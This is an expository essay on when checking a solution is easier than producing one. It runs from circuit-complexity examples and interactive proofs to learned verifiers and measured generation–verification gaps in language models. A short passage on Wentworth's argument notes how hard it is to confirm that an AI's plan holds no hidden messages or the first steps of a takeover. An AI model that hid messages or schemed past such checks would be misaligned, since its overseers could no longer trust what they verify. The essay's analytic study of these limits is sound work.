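Bits give an example that needs no conjecture. Viola (2010), in *The complexity of distributions*, credits it to László Babai and to Ravi Boppana and Jeffrey Lagarias. The producer draws random bits x₁ to xₙ and outputs

x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₂ XOR x₃, …, xₙ₋₁ XOR xₙ, and finally xₙ.

Among the first n outputs, every random bit except xₙ appears twice. XORing those outputs therefore leaves xₙ, so the final output is their parity. From the random bits 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 the producer gets the string 11010 and the parity bit 1, which is right because 11010 contains three 1s.

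Each output depends on at most two random bits. A checker that receives only the string and the parity bit has to compute parity, which AC0 circuits cannot do. This proves that, at constant precision, one pass can produce a correct pair, given random bits and enough padding, but no single pass can check such pairs at every length. Log precision removes the gap, as in the earlier parity examples.

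The first n outputs are the neighboring XORs, read from the other end, that appeared in the earlier discussion of functions that are shallow in one direction. *Fine-grained Cryptography* presents them as a one-way permutation against AC0 circuits. Checking was easy in the earlier discussion because the checker received the whole original string, but here it receives only the last bit.

Boppana and Lagarias, in *One-Way Functions and Circuit Complexity*, use multiplication by 3 modulo 2ⁿ instead. Modulo 16, for example, 7 becomes 5, because 21 leaves a remainder of 5. AC0 circuits can multiply by 3 but cannot reverse the multiplication, since that would let them decide whether the number of 1s in a string is a multiple of 3, which they cannot do. If a producer picks 7 and publishes it with 5, the checker only has to multiply, but if the producer publishes 5 with only the first binary digit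 of 7, the checker has to reverse the multiplication.

Many other functions allow the same trick. Viola shows that AC0 circuits can generate random strings, each with a bit indicating whether most of the string is 1s, with exponentially small error, although they can't compute majority. In 2010 Viola posed the open challenge of finding any explicit yes-or-no function for which no polynomial-size AC0 circuit could generate such pairs.

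But choosing at random can also be harder than checking. *Symmetric Distributions from Shallow Circuits* (2025) shows that if each output of a circuit depends on a fixed number of inputs, the circuit can choose evenly among all strings with certain permitted numbers of 1s for very few sets of numbers. Shachar Lovett and Viola proved that even AC0 circuits cannot generate random members of a good error-correcting code, which is a large set of strings, any two of which differ in a sizable share of their positions. Yet an AC0 circuit can check whether a string belongs to some good codes, because every rule in those codes involves only a few bits. Producing one member of a linear code is easy, since the string of all 0s always belongs, but that doesn't help someone who needs a random member.

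### The seed is a trace

The random orders are a trace of the computation the checker has to do. If the cups start in order r₀, then r₁ is their order after the first instruction, r₂ after the second, and so on. A checker who receives these orders can test every line and the net instruction at once. The example is therefore consistent with the previous section, where one pass could check any computation given its trace. Here the producer drew the trace first, wrote a question to fit it, and published the question without the trace.

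Sending only r₀ would not help, because the checker would still have to follow the instructions one after another to find the other orders.

The producer therefore has an advantage only if it chose the list of instructions. If someone else supplies the list, the producer has no orders to start from and has to multiply, just as the checker does. When a question has only one right answer, as here, checking is never much harder than answering.

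### Writing the list token by token

A language model that writes such a list from scratch has no secret orders to work from. Software makes the random choices by sampling a token after each forward pass, and the next pass gets no information about each choice beyond the token itself.

The n instructions are easy to generate. All 120 possible instructions are equally likely at each step, regardless of what came before, so the model can give each a probability of 1/120. The net instruction is hard because its only correct value is the product of those n instructions, and the model has no more information for computing it than the checker does.

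Changing the order of writing doesn't avoid the problem. If the model writes the net instruction first, the last instruction in the list has to make the product equal the net instruction, so it depends on all the others.

*Improving Sequential Latent Variable Models with Autoregressive Flows* (2020) describes the same difficulty in models of audio and video. When a sequence depends on hidden variables, predicting the next item from the visible items alone requires averaging over all possible values of the hidden ones, which is usually intractable. For the cups, the hidden variables are the random orders. Only 120 sets of orders fit a given list, and all of them give the same net instruction, but finding any one of them requires multiplying the list.

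The model regains the advantage if it first writes the random orders as a chain of thought, because each later token then takes only two lookups. If the reader can see the chain, it serves as the trace and the check is shallow. The reader has to multiply the instructions if the company running the model shows only those, or if the random orders come from a hidden part of the prompt.

### Wentworth's argument

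John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes a more general case in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. P versus NP, which people often take as a sign that checking is easier than solving, concerns only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can at most suggest that checking is easier for those problems. Wentworth's counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. This is easy, since an empty program halts, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

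Unlike in the cups example, the producer here has no secret. It can pick an easy answer from infinitely many right ones, while the checker must handle any program it is given. Several commenters objected to comparing these two tasks. One argued that the producer's equivalent task would be to generate every program that halts, which is also impossible.

Another commenter argued that the checker doesn't need to handle every possible answer, because it can reject whatever it can't confirm and ask for another try. For instance, it could accept only programs without loops or recursion, which always halt, are easy to recognize, and are no harder to write. In the cups example, the checker would reject any list that arrives without its orders.

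Wentworth replied that a producer may be deliberately looking for objects that fool the checker. How much this matters depends on the test for acceptance. If the checker accepts only programs without loops, every accepted program halts, even if its author is hostile. A reviewer who accepts whatever looks fine after careful reading has no such guarantee, and asking for another try gives the author another chance to fool the reviewer. However, a rule against loops excludes most useful programs as they are usually written. If nobody can write a version that meets the rule and still does the job, the checker rejects everything.

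Checking a proof can be harder than generating one when the kind of proof is fixed. P and NP, however, classify problems without fixing the kind of proof. A checker can therefore use no proof and solve the problem itself, so with the best choice of proof, checking is never harder than solving.

One commenter noticed that randomness limits this argument. If a solution comes from a simple method with no random choices, a checker who knows the method can rerun it and compare the results. But if the producer used N random bits, the checker has 2^N possibilities to try. The same discussion gives the example of semiprimes, which are products of two primes. Whoever multiplied 83 by 97 knows that 8,051 is a semiprime, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm that a large number is a semiprime without being told its factors. The random choices are again the witness, and publishing them makes the check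 easy.

Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. The post attributes to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, the view that checking is generally easy, which would allow people to delegate alignment research to AI systems. Wentworth disagrees, citing office chairs and desks that cause neck pain only after long use, in ways that buyers don't notice. Some commenters answered that this is evidence against "checking is easy" but not against "checking is easier than producing", because a buyer who overlooks a chair's flaws would have even more trouble building a better one. Checking can be hard even when it is no harder than producing. For example, judging a bare product of permutations is no harder than computing it, yet neither seems to fit in one pass. Wentworth is concerned with how hard checking is in itself, because a single property that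 is both essential for safety and hard to verify would be enough to block delegation.

### Claims about every case

Many of the properties people most want to verify are claims about every case, such as "no shorter route exists" or "this program never fails". One counterexample can refute such a claim, but it may remain unproved no matter how many tests succeed. A commenter on Wentworth's first post noted that a correct report of a security hole is usually easy to confirm. Another replied that fixing reported holes one after another never proves that none remain.

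Complexity theorists study these claims through the class coNP, which contains the yes-or-no problems where every "no" answer has a proof of polynomial length that a computer can check in polynomial time. Sudoku illustrates the difference from NP. If a puzzle has no solution, there is no completed grid to show, and the obvious proof is a record of a full search, which can be exponentially long. For a formula with 100 true-or-false variables, a record of every assignment would have about 10³⁰ entries.

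NP = coNP if and only if every "no" answer to an NP problem has a short proof. Most theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. If P = NP, then NP = coNP, because the trace of a fast algorithm would be a short proof of either answer. Proving that NP ≠ coNP would therefore prove that P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP is not known to imply NP ≠ coNP.

Checking is hard here because there is no short witness. A computation trace can make a short witness checkable at low depth, but it doesn't help when no short witness exists, because the trace itself would be too long.

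Some claims about every case do have short witnesses. Suppose the only arrows on a map lead from A to C, C to D, D to A and B to D. Listing the set A, C and D is enough to show that no route leads from A to B, because the set contains A but not B and no arrow leads out of it. A circuit can test all the arrows at once, so this check is in AC0. Finding such a set settles whether a route exists, which one pass can't do on every map unless TC0 = NL.

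Programmers use the same idea when they prove that a program never fails. For example, a program might have a counter that starts at 0, goes up by 2 or 4 at each step, and causes a failure if it reaches 7. The statement "the counter is even" is true at the start, stays true after every step, and rules out 7, so the counter never causes a failure, no matter how long the program runs. But in a large program, the claim that every step preserves such a statement is itself a claim about every case, and it may have no short proof.

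Checking claims about programs in general can be even harder than checking claims in coNP. A program that halts has a witness, the trace of its run, though the trace may be far longer than the program. But no reliable proof system can confirm every case of a program running forever. If one could, a computer could decide whether any program halts by running it while searching for a proof that it never stops. Eventually, either the program would halt or the search would find a proof. Alan Turing showed that deciding this is impossible in general.

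*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) points out that finding a language model's most probable complete text can be hard even when its next-token probabilities are easy to compute. One pass over a text gives its probability, so a single more probable text is enough to refute a claim that some text is the most probable. Confirming the claim means ruling out every other text. A commenter on Wentworth's post similarly places the question of whether a plan is free of hidden messages near coNP. The commenter also suggests that recognizing the first half of a strategy to take over the world may be closer to PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which contains both NP and coNP.

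Sometimes even the producer has no witness. In a boson sampling experiment, physicists send photons through an optical network and record where they come out. The results should follow a probability distribution that ordinary computers are believed to find very hard to reproduce. In *Updates!*, Aaronson describes an experiment in China with 3,050 photons and notes that checking the outputs directly on an ordinary computer takes exponential time. The physicists can't shorten the check by revealing a seed, because the device never used one.

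The table sorts the main cases by who holds the witness. The conditions refer to checks and productions in a single pass.

| Situation | Who holds the witness | Which side needs more depth |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else supplies the cup instructions; the producer gives only the net result | Neither | Neither, beyond a few levels |
| Same, but the producer also gives every intermediate order | Both | Producer, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
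| The producer makes the instructions from secret random orders | Producer only | Checker, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| The producer makes a string and its parity from secret random bits | Producer only | Checker, if limited to AC0 (proved) |
| The producer starts from random orders and publishes them | Both | Neither |
| A model writes the instructions and net result with no random orders in its context | Neither | Neither, beyond a few levels |
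| The producer claims that no route exists and gives a closed set of points | Both | Producer, if TC0 ≠ NL |
| Someone else supplies a formula; the producer claims that no assignment satisfies it | Neither; a short witness may not exist | Neither, beyond a few levels |

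## What does a checker gain by writing its own reasoning or questioning the producer?

So far the checker has read what the producer supplied and given a verdict in one pass. If it can write a chain of thought first, it can solve many problems itself and compare its result with the proposed answer. A transformer that can write polynomially many steps can decide exactly the problems in P, so such a checker needs no witness or trace for any of them. For the list of cup instructions that ended in BAECD, it would write the order after each instruction and check whether the last one matches the proposed answer.

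A checker that writes its own reasoning does as much work as someone solving the problem. If both the producer and the checker can write chains of polynomial length, every gap that depended on TC0 being smaller than NC1, NL or P disappears. The gap between P and NP remains, because the checker can confirm any witness for an NP problem, but the producer can find witnesses for all NP problems only if P = NP. The checker carries out the polynomial-time check itself, so the producer doesn't have to attach a trace of it.

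A partial trace lets copies of a checker split the work and run in parallel. Suppose a list has 10,000 instructions and the producer gives the resulting order after every hundredth one. A single checker would have to write 10,000 orders in sequence, but a hundred copies could each take one gap and write 100. This makes the longest chain a hundred times shorter without changing the total amount of writing.

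### Questions with known answers

A one-pass checker can also question the producer. In the simplest case, it requests the missing trace, which it can then test in one pass.

Questioning can work even if the producer only ever gives bare answers. The previous section described how to use secret random orders r₀, r₁, …, rₙ to write a list of instructions with a known net effect. There the producer held the secret, but here the checker does. It flips a coin and sends the producer one of two lists:

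- **Heads:** a test list made only from the secret orders, so the checker already knows its net effect.
- **Tails:** the real list, disguised by the previous section's randomization (xᵢ becomes rᵢ₋₁⁻¹xᵢrᵢ), which the checker can undo in the reply.

For example, the instructions 23451 and 21345 have the net effect 32451. The secret orders BACDE, EDCBA and ACBDE disguise them as 25431 and 43521. An honest producer replies that the net effect of the disguised instructions is 34152, and the checker removes the disguise to get 32451.

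The producer can't tell a test from a disguised list, because every possible list is equally likely in both cases. If its original answer was wrong, a truthful reply exposes the error on tails. To hide the error, the producer would have to reply falsely on tails and truthfully on heads, without knowing how the coin landed. A wrong answer therefore passes one round at most half the time, and passes 20 rounds with fresh secrets less than once in a million times. This only works if the producer can't see or predict the checker's random choices.

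Each instruction the checker sends depends on one real instruction, two random orders and the coin, and the checker's verdict in each round depends on only a few symbols. Constant-depth circuits can therefore run the checker even if every gate has only two inputs. These circuits can't multiply the list, because each output depends on a fixed number of input bits while the product depends on every instruction. This proves the gap between checking and computing for these circuits. Transformers can read every position, so for them the gap still depends on the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1.

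In program checking, the producer is a program, and the checker tests its output on one input by running it on others. *A (De)constructive Approach to Program Checking* (Gutfreund, Healy and colleagues, 2007) gives checkers that provably need less circuit depth than any program that solves the problem. These include constant-depth checkers for matrix multiplication, inversion, determinant and rank. The method also gives checkers of depth proportional to log n for many problems that randomized circuits can solve in depth proportional to log² n.

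### Constant-depth checkers in interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a producer, usually called the prover, exchanges messages with a checker to convince it that a claim is true. The checker has polynomial time and random bits, while the prover may have unlimited computing power. An honest prover can convince the checker of any true claim, and no prover has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

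Goldwasser, Gutfreund and colleagues showed in *Verifying and decoding in constant depth* (2007) how to turn such a proof into one where the checker needs only constant depth in each round. Rothblum's doctoral thesis, *Delegating computation reliably* (2009), presents the conversion as a form of delegation, in which a weak device gives work to a stronger one it doesn't trust.

If gates can have any number of inputs, there is a simple way to do this:

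1. Rewrite the conversation so that the checker's messages are nothing but random bits. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed in the 1980s that this is always possible, with a small number of extra rounds. The checker then doesn't have to compute its questions.
2. At the end, the checker would normally run a polynomial-time calculation on the whole conversation to reach its verdict. Instead, the prover writes out a trace of that calculation.
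3. The checker tests every step of the trace at once.

With two-input gates, the last step no longer works, because a constant-depth circuit's verdict can depend on only a fixed number of bits. Goldwasser and colleagues also handled this case, but some fixed chance of error remains. Without interaction, circuits this weak have no proof system even for majority.

Interaction also helps with claims about every case, which may have no short witness. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published a way to check how many assignments satisfy a formula. The earlier example, "a or b" and "b or c", has five satisfying assignments. The expression (a + b − ab)(b + c − bc) equals 1 for those five and 0 for the other three. Summing it over the four settings of b and c gives a + 2, which is 2 when a is 0 and 3 when a is 1, for a total of 5.

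Suppose the prover claims that the total is 6. It has to send an expression in a, such as 2a + 2, whose values at a = 0 and a = 1 add up to 6. The checker picks a random number for a, say 7. The true expression gives 9 and the false one gives 16, so the prover has to defend the false claim that the remaining total is 16. The next round does the same for b, and so on. After the last variable, the checker evaluates the original expression itself and finds the mismatch. The checker misses the false claim only if a random number is one of the few points where the true and false expressions agree, which is unlikely if the numbers come from a large enough range.

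A formula has no satisfying assignment exactly when the total is zero, so this method can confirm a "no" without listing every failed assignment. Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem in PSPACE the same year. But the rounds have to happen one after another, and a formula with 1,000 variables takes about 1,000 of them, even if each is shallow. The prover also needs enough computing power to count satisfying assignments.

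*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) presents interactive proofs for problems that the prover can solve in polynomial time. The checker runs in nearly linear time if the original computation has low depth. The checker's running time grows slowly with the computation's size but as a power of its depth, so the checker saves the least time on long sequential computations.

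### Models trained to prove their answers

Noga Amit and colleagues brought interactive proofs to machine learning in 2024 with Self-Proving Models. Such a model learns to produce an answer and then prove to a fixed checker that it is right. The checker's guarantee against accepting wrong answers covers every question and doesn't depend on how the model was trained. A poorly trained model just fails to convince the checker more often.

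One of their test problems was finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose the model answers 6 for 84 and 30. The checker can confirm that 6 divides both, but 3 would pass that test too. The model therefore also supplies −1 and 3, because 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must divide the left side, so it must divide 6 and can't be larger than 6. The check takes a few multiplications and divisions, which are in TC0, while nobody knows how to compute greatest common divisors in constant depth. This proof is a single message, but the same definition allows the checker to ask several rounds of questions.

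A fixed checker of this kind needs a precise test for the answer. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where nobody can write such a test and the checker has to learn from examples of reasoning in ordinary language.

### When a checker can do the producer's job

In a maze, a checker that approves any move into an open corridor can confirm that a finished route is valid. If the checker approves only moves that lead to the exit, someone can also use it to find the route, by proposing each corridor in turn at every junction and taking one that it approves.

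Balcan and colleagues make this distinction precise. A checker is "overall sound" if it never accepts a complete chain that is wrong. It is "stepwise sound" if it accepts an unfinished chain only when some correct solution begins that way. Suppose each problem has exactly one correct chain, and a stepwise sound checker accepts it. A generator can then try every possible next step, keep the one that passes, and repeat. With 1,000 possible steps and a 50-step solution, this takes at most 50,000 calls to the checker, even though there are 10^150 possible chains.

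A generator can also be used for checking when there is only one correct chain, because the checker can generate that chain and compare it with the one submitted. When there are several correct chains, a stepwise checker that accepts them all can still guide a generator, but a generator that finds one of them can't recognize the others.

The conversion is practical only if the number of possible steps is small. Balcan and colleagues illustrate this with logical formulas that have exactly one satisfying assignment. If each step sets one variable, an overall sound checker can simply test every clause once the assignment is complete. Testing the clauses is easy, but no efficient algorithm, even a randomized one, can find the assignment for all such formulas unless RP = NP, which most theorists doubt. A stepwise sound checker would have to recognize a wrong value for the first variable immediately,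 so an efficient one could be used to find the assignment one variable at a time. If a single step sets all n variables, even a stepwise sound checker is easy to build, but a generator that relies on it would have to try up to 2ⁿ steps.

This limits what a one-pass checker can do. It can often test whether each step follows from earlier ones. If it could also identify which steps lead to a solution, and there were only polynomially many candidate steps, a chain of thought could solve the problem in polynomial time.

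### Learning to check a producer that tries again

A learned checker can do well on ordinary solutions and still fail when a generator uses its feedback. If it has an independent 1% chance of accepting each wrong chain, a generator that submits 100 wrong chains has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. The generator may also start to write chains unlike any in the checker's training data.

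Balcan and colleagues therefore also consider a stricter goal, in which on most problems the checker accepts no wrong chain, whatever the generator writes. If each problem has only a few correct chains and the training data includes all of them, the number of training problems needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible checkers. About 1,800 problems are enough to choose among a million checkers with 99% confidence that the chosen one fails on at most 1% of problems. If problems have many correct chains and the data includes only one random chain for each, the number needed can grow in proportion to the number of possible checkers.

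The follow-up, *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), explains how letting a checker accept a few wrong chains can reduce its total number of mistakes. Suppose exactly one of a million chains is wrong, and the checker doesn't know which. If it must never accept a wrong chain, it has to reject each correct one until it is told that the chain is correct, which can mean 999,999 mistakes. If it may accept a wrong chain once, it can accept everything until the wrong chain turns up, and it makes only one mistake.

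The paper then uses a learned checker to improve a weak generator. If a generator gets each step right half the time, it completes a 20-step solution about once in a million attempts. With a perfect checker that rejects bad steps as they appear, it needs about 40 proposed steps on average. The proposals can come from several generators, such as one that is good at calculus and another that is good at geometry, as long as at each step at least one of them has a reasonable chance of being right.

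If no proposal passes after enough attempts, the system answers "I don't know". How often it gives a wrong solution depends on how often the checker accepts bad steps. When the checker rejects good steps, the main effect is that the system gives up more often.

The result assumes that one of the possible checkers is perfect. It also assumes that the generator can always continue from an accepted chain, so "correct" has to mean both valid and useful. A checker that tests only validity might approve true but pointless statements until the generator runs out of steps.

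A checker that learns only from conversations between the generator and a perfect checker never sees what happens after its own mistakes. Balcan and colleagues construct a generator that behaves normally until the checker rejects a good step, then often proposes a particular bad one. The perfect checker never rejects a good step, so the bad step never appears in the training data. The problem is solved if the learner checks the generator's proposals during training and has its mistakes corrected. For a class of checkers with VC dimension d (a measure of the class's complexity), this can reduce the rate of accepted errors by a factor of about d for the same number of examples.

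### Verifiers that reason before they judge

Many early verifiers for language models read a problem and a proposed solution in one pass and output a score. A variant outputs a single token, "yes" or "no". Both are subject to the limits on what a transformer can compute in one pass, which matter more when a solution leaves out steps.

In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), Lunjun Zhang and colleagues trained language models to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025), Singhi, Bansal and colleagues used this method with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each model first wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. GPT-4o, a stronger model, then critiqued these solutions with access to the reference solutions. The researchers kept the critiques that reached the right verdict, balanced the numbers of "yes" and "no" verdicts, and trained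 the smaller models on them. To score a solution, a trained model wrote a critique, and the score was the probability it then gave to "yes". Averaging over several critiques made the score more accurate.

Singhi and colleagues report that score-only verifiers had become less popular by 2025 because they were harder to train and usually performed worse. The theory predicts an advantage for verifiers that write out their reasoning, but it may not fully explain the difference, because critiques also give a model much more to learn from than right-or-wrong labels. To separate the two effects, researchers could train a verifier on critiques that it can't read back, as Li and colleagues did with their "hint" training on permutations.

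Other verifiers, called process reward models, judge each step separately. Balcan and colleagues cite studies in which training on step labels gave better results than training on final-answer labels alone. Developers use process reward models to choose among finished solutions, guide a search through partial ones, and train generators.

### When checking is worth the compute

The main alternative to a verifier is majority voting, in which a model solves the problem many times and the most common answer wins. Earlier comparisons gave both methods the same number of solutions. By that measure, Llama-3.1-8B with 32 critiques per solution matched voting with a quarter as many solutions. Singhi and colleagues pointed out that this leaves out the cost of writing the critiques. They measured the total cost as

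C = S(1 + λV),

where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of critiques per solution, and λ is the length of a critique divided by the length of a solution. They set λ to 2 for the two smaller models, which could write up to 2,048 tokens per critique and 1,024 per solution, and to 1 for Llama-3.3-70B, which they used without special training. With λ = 2 and 32 critiques, one checked solution costs as much as 65 unchecked ones.

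With this cost included, voting was better on small budgets and checking was better on large ones:

| Model and task | Compute needed to match voting | Best gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8 times as much | 3.8% | 128 times as much |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | Almost double | 256 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
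| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA Diamond (science) | – | 2.5% | 256 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |

Checking eventually beats voting because voting stops improving. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing from voting over more than about 128 solutions. If a model's most common answer is wrong, more votes don't help, but a verifier can still pick out a rare correct solution. Checking helps most on hard problems, where the relative gain on MATH reached 30%.

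Several of the gains are very small. The tests used 128 problems from MATH and 64 from GPQA Diamond, so a 1.7% gain on MATH and a 2.5% gain on GPQA Diamond each amount to about two problems. The larger gains on hard problems are better evidence that checking helps.

Better verifiers also make checking worthwhile at smaller compute budgets. The trained version of Llama-3.1-8B needed up to 16 times less compute than the untrained one to reach the same accuracy. Singhi and colleagues found that the best way to divide a compute budget C is to increase the number of solutions roughly as C^0.57 and the number of critiques per solution as C^0.39. With 100 times the compute, that means about 14 times as many solutions and six times as many critiques of each.

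The formula counts only the tokens a model writes, so it puts the compute for a one-token verdict near zero, with λ around 0.001. But reading takes about as much arithmetic as writing, so a one-token check uses about as much compute as one more solution, although it takes far less time. Such a check is worthwhile if it improves accuracy more than doubling the number of solutions would.

Learned verifiers have since become part of systems that solve much harder problems. Balcan and colleagues describe them as integral to gold-level results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and to solutions to open research problems in 2026. Olympiad problems require full proofs, and two correct proofs rarely match word for word, so a simple majority vote can't choose among candidate proofs.

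## Do trained language models show the predicted gap?

The theorems so far concern whether suitable weights exist and how transformers handle inputs that grow without limit. A deployed model has a fixed number of layers, a bounded context length and the weights that training produced. A large enough lookup table can solve any problem on inputs of bounded length in constant depth, so complexity classes can't rule out any result on a benchmark of short questions.

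Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved, without relying on any conjecture, that a transformer with L layers fails at a certain chain of L dependent lookups once the input is long enough. A deeper transformer might still manage the same chain, so the theorem doesn't place the problem outside TC0. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculated that the theorem starts to apply to Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, at an input of about 10^(10^34) tokens. Benchmark questions have a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, which is far too short for the theorem to apply to this model.

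However, the mechanism behind the theorems operates at every input length. Even on a short input, only a written token can carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. The theory doesn't predict how many dependent steps a particular model can manage, but it does predict how accuracy changes as the number of steps rises. A model that has to answer in one pass should get worse, and so should a model that judges bare answers in one pass. A model that writes out its steps, or checks a complete trace, should lose much less accuracy.

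### Accuracy and the number of steps

Kurtulush tested the part of this prediction about producing answers. Three models without a hidden reasoning phase (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-32B) answered up to 800 questions from each of five benchmarks, once directly and once with a chain of thought of up to 2,048 tokens. Direct answers could take at most 32 tokens, or 64 on the MATH dataset and 256 for the programs in HumanEval. For most questions, this left very little room for working.

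| Benchmark | Assigned class | Direct accuracy | With a chain of thought | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | P-complete | 14–40% | 74–94% | +54 to +68 |
| MATH (competition problems) | P-complete | 5–32% | 63–87% | +55 to +68 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | L | 52–74% | 46–85% | −29 to +23 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | TC0 | 69–82% | 71–84% | +2 to +5 |
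| ARC-Challenge (school science) | TC0 | 82–95% | 86–95% | 0 to +3 |

The class labels are not sound, which weakens this apparent confirmation. A complexity class describes problems whose size can grow without limit, but a GSM8K problem takes between two and eight steps. Any fixed number of additions and multiplications is in TC0. Even if the number of steps could grow, a calculation that uses each intermediate result only once can be rearranged into a circuit whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. P-complete problems seem to need far more depth than that.

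The finer labels are worse. Kurtulush matched ARC with "sparse parity", which means deciding whether a few selected bits contain an odd number of 1s. When a second language model, Gemma-2-27B, classified individual questions, it agreed with that label for 1.5% of the ARC questions. Its overall agreement with the labels was 0.293, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the target of 0.7 that Kurtulush had set in advance. Kurtulush reports this and relies only on the broader depth classes, but those classes don't distinguish a short calculation from a P-complete problem.

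The study also reports a correlation of 0.661 between depth class and the benefit of a chain of thought. The study assigns only two depth values, and it gives HumanEval the same value as the supposedly P-complete benchmarks. The high direct scores on MMLU and ARC may partly come from questions in the training data, which would leave little room for a chain of thought to improve the scores.

Comparisons within a benchmark avoid the labels altogether, and they are the best evidence in the study. Here are the results for Qwen-2.5-32B, with the number of steps estimated from the number of equations (MATH) or calculator operations (GSM8K):

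| Steps | MATH, direct | MATH, with chain | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 88.3% | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 31.0% | 88.4% | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 21.7% | 85.1% | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 15.4% | 82.7% | 7.1% | 92.9% |

Direct accuracy falls steeply while accuracy with a chain barely changes, as the theory predicts, though the last GSM8K row has only 14 problems. Memorized answers don't explain the pattern on GSM8K, since the chain still raised accuracy by 60 to 65 points when the names and numbers in the problems were changed. Kurtulush reports a similar decline on HumanEval, but those figures are inconsistent, because the groups average about 16% for direct answers while the same model's overall score is 62%.

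Factors other than serial depth could still explain the result. Problems with more steps may also have longer texts and larger numbers. A chain of thought gives the model both more computation and somewhere to store results, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Replacing the chain with dots, as Amiri and colleagues did for parity, would help separate them. It is also odd that a 64-layer network struggles after four to six operations, since it ought to have enough layers for more. The limit probably depends on how the network learns to use its layers as well as on how many it has.

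### The gap as researchers measure it

Most experiments on checking start from a different quantity. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had a model write 128 responses to each question and score every response, and then discarded those with low scores. The generation–verification gap is the accuracy of the responses that remain minus the accuracy of all of them:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(u_g)]) − J(f)

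Here f is the generator, g is the checker, J is average accuracy, u_g is the checker's score and w turns that score into a decision to keep or discard. If 40% of a model's responses are correct before filtering and 46% afterwards, the gap is 6 points. The relative gap is the improvement on each question divided by the room for improvement. In this example it would be 6 out of 60, or 10%.

This gap is not the difference in depth that the theorems describe, because the generator writes out its reasoning and the limits on a single pass don't apply to it. The gap also depends on how much the responses vary. If all 128 responses to a question are the same, filtering can't help, however good the checker is.

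Song and colleagues compared several ways for a model to score a response. One is a one-pass check of a written solution, in which the model reads the response and the score is the probability it gives to the word "Correct". In another, the written check, the model writes a justification and then a score from 1 to 10. For the four sizes of Qwen-2, from smallest to largest, the one-pass check raised accuracy by 3.4, 5.3, 4.7 and 2.4 points, and the written check raised it by 0.6, 2.8, 2.0 and 2.1. A single pass over a written solution can therefore provide a useful signal. However, the one-pass check was less reliable, since it gave no improvement for some medium-sized models, while written checks always helped models of medium size or larger.

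The main experiments used base models, which have only learned to predict text, to avoid the effects of later training. On GSM8K and MATH, the smallest models had almost no gap. With written scores, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute, perhaps in proportion to its logarithm, but the absolute gap showed no such trend. With the other model held fixed, a larger checker increased the gap and a larger generator reduced it, presumably because the larger generator's remaining errors were harder to spot.

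Training can also shrink the gap. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their own filtered responses, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Feng and colleagues' peer-training method cut the average gap by 26–40% in models with one to two billion parameters and raised accuracy by two to four points. Because the gap shrank this easily without any change to the architecture, it probably reflected what the generator had learned more than what it could compute.

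Sudoku produced the strangest result. Song and colleagues used 288 puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid and let the models reason in writing. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers with its own checks raised this to 25.8%. Filtering made no real difference for the three smaller versions. Checking a finished grid takes constant depth and very little computation, yet the smaller models couldn't do it well enough to improve their answers. Song and colleagues suspect that the training text contained many examples of checking mathematics and few of checking Sudoku.

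### Recognizing facts

Recalling a fact doesn't require a long chain of dependent steps, so serial depth gives no reason to expect a gap between checking an answer and producing one. Early evidence was consistent with this. On 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset, Song and colleagues found gaps below one point for every size of Qwen-2, even though the largest model answered 41% of the questions correctly.

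Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that a gap between stating facts and checking them appears only at certain stages of learning. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each, all written as statements. They then tested whether each model could state the fact, accept it when asked, and reject a false version.

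Every model learned to recognize facts before it learned to recall them. The gap between the two abilities opened early in training and usually closed as both approached their maximum, although the smallest Phi-4 model kept a gap throughout. Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models stated the new answer but often accepted both versions.

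Larger commercial models showed a similar pattern. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, which differ in how much people write about them. The models were weak at both producing and checking the least-covered facts and strong at both for the best-covered ones. The gap between the two abilities appeared for facts with intermediate coverage. More reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to either ability, which fits the idea that the difficulty is unrelated to serial steps.

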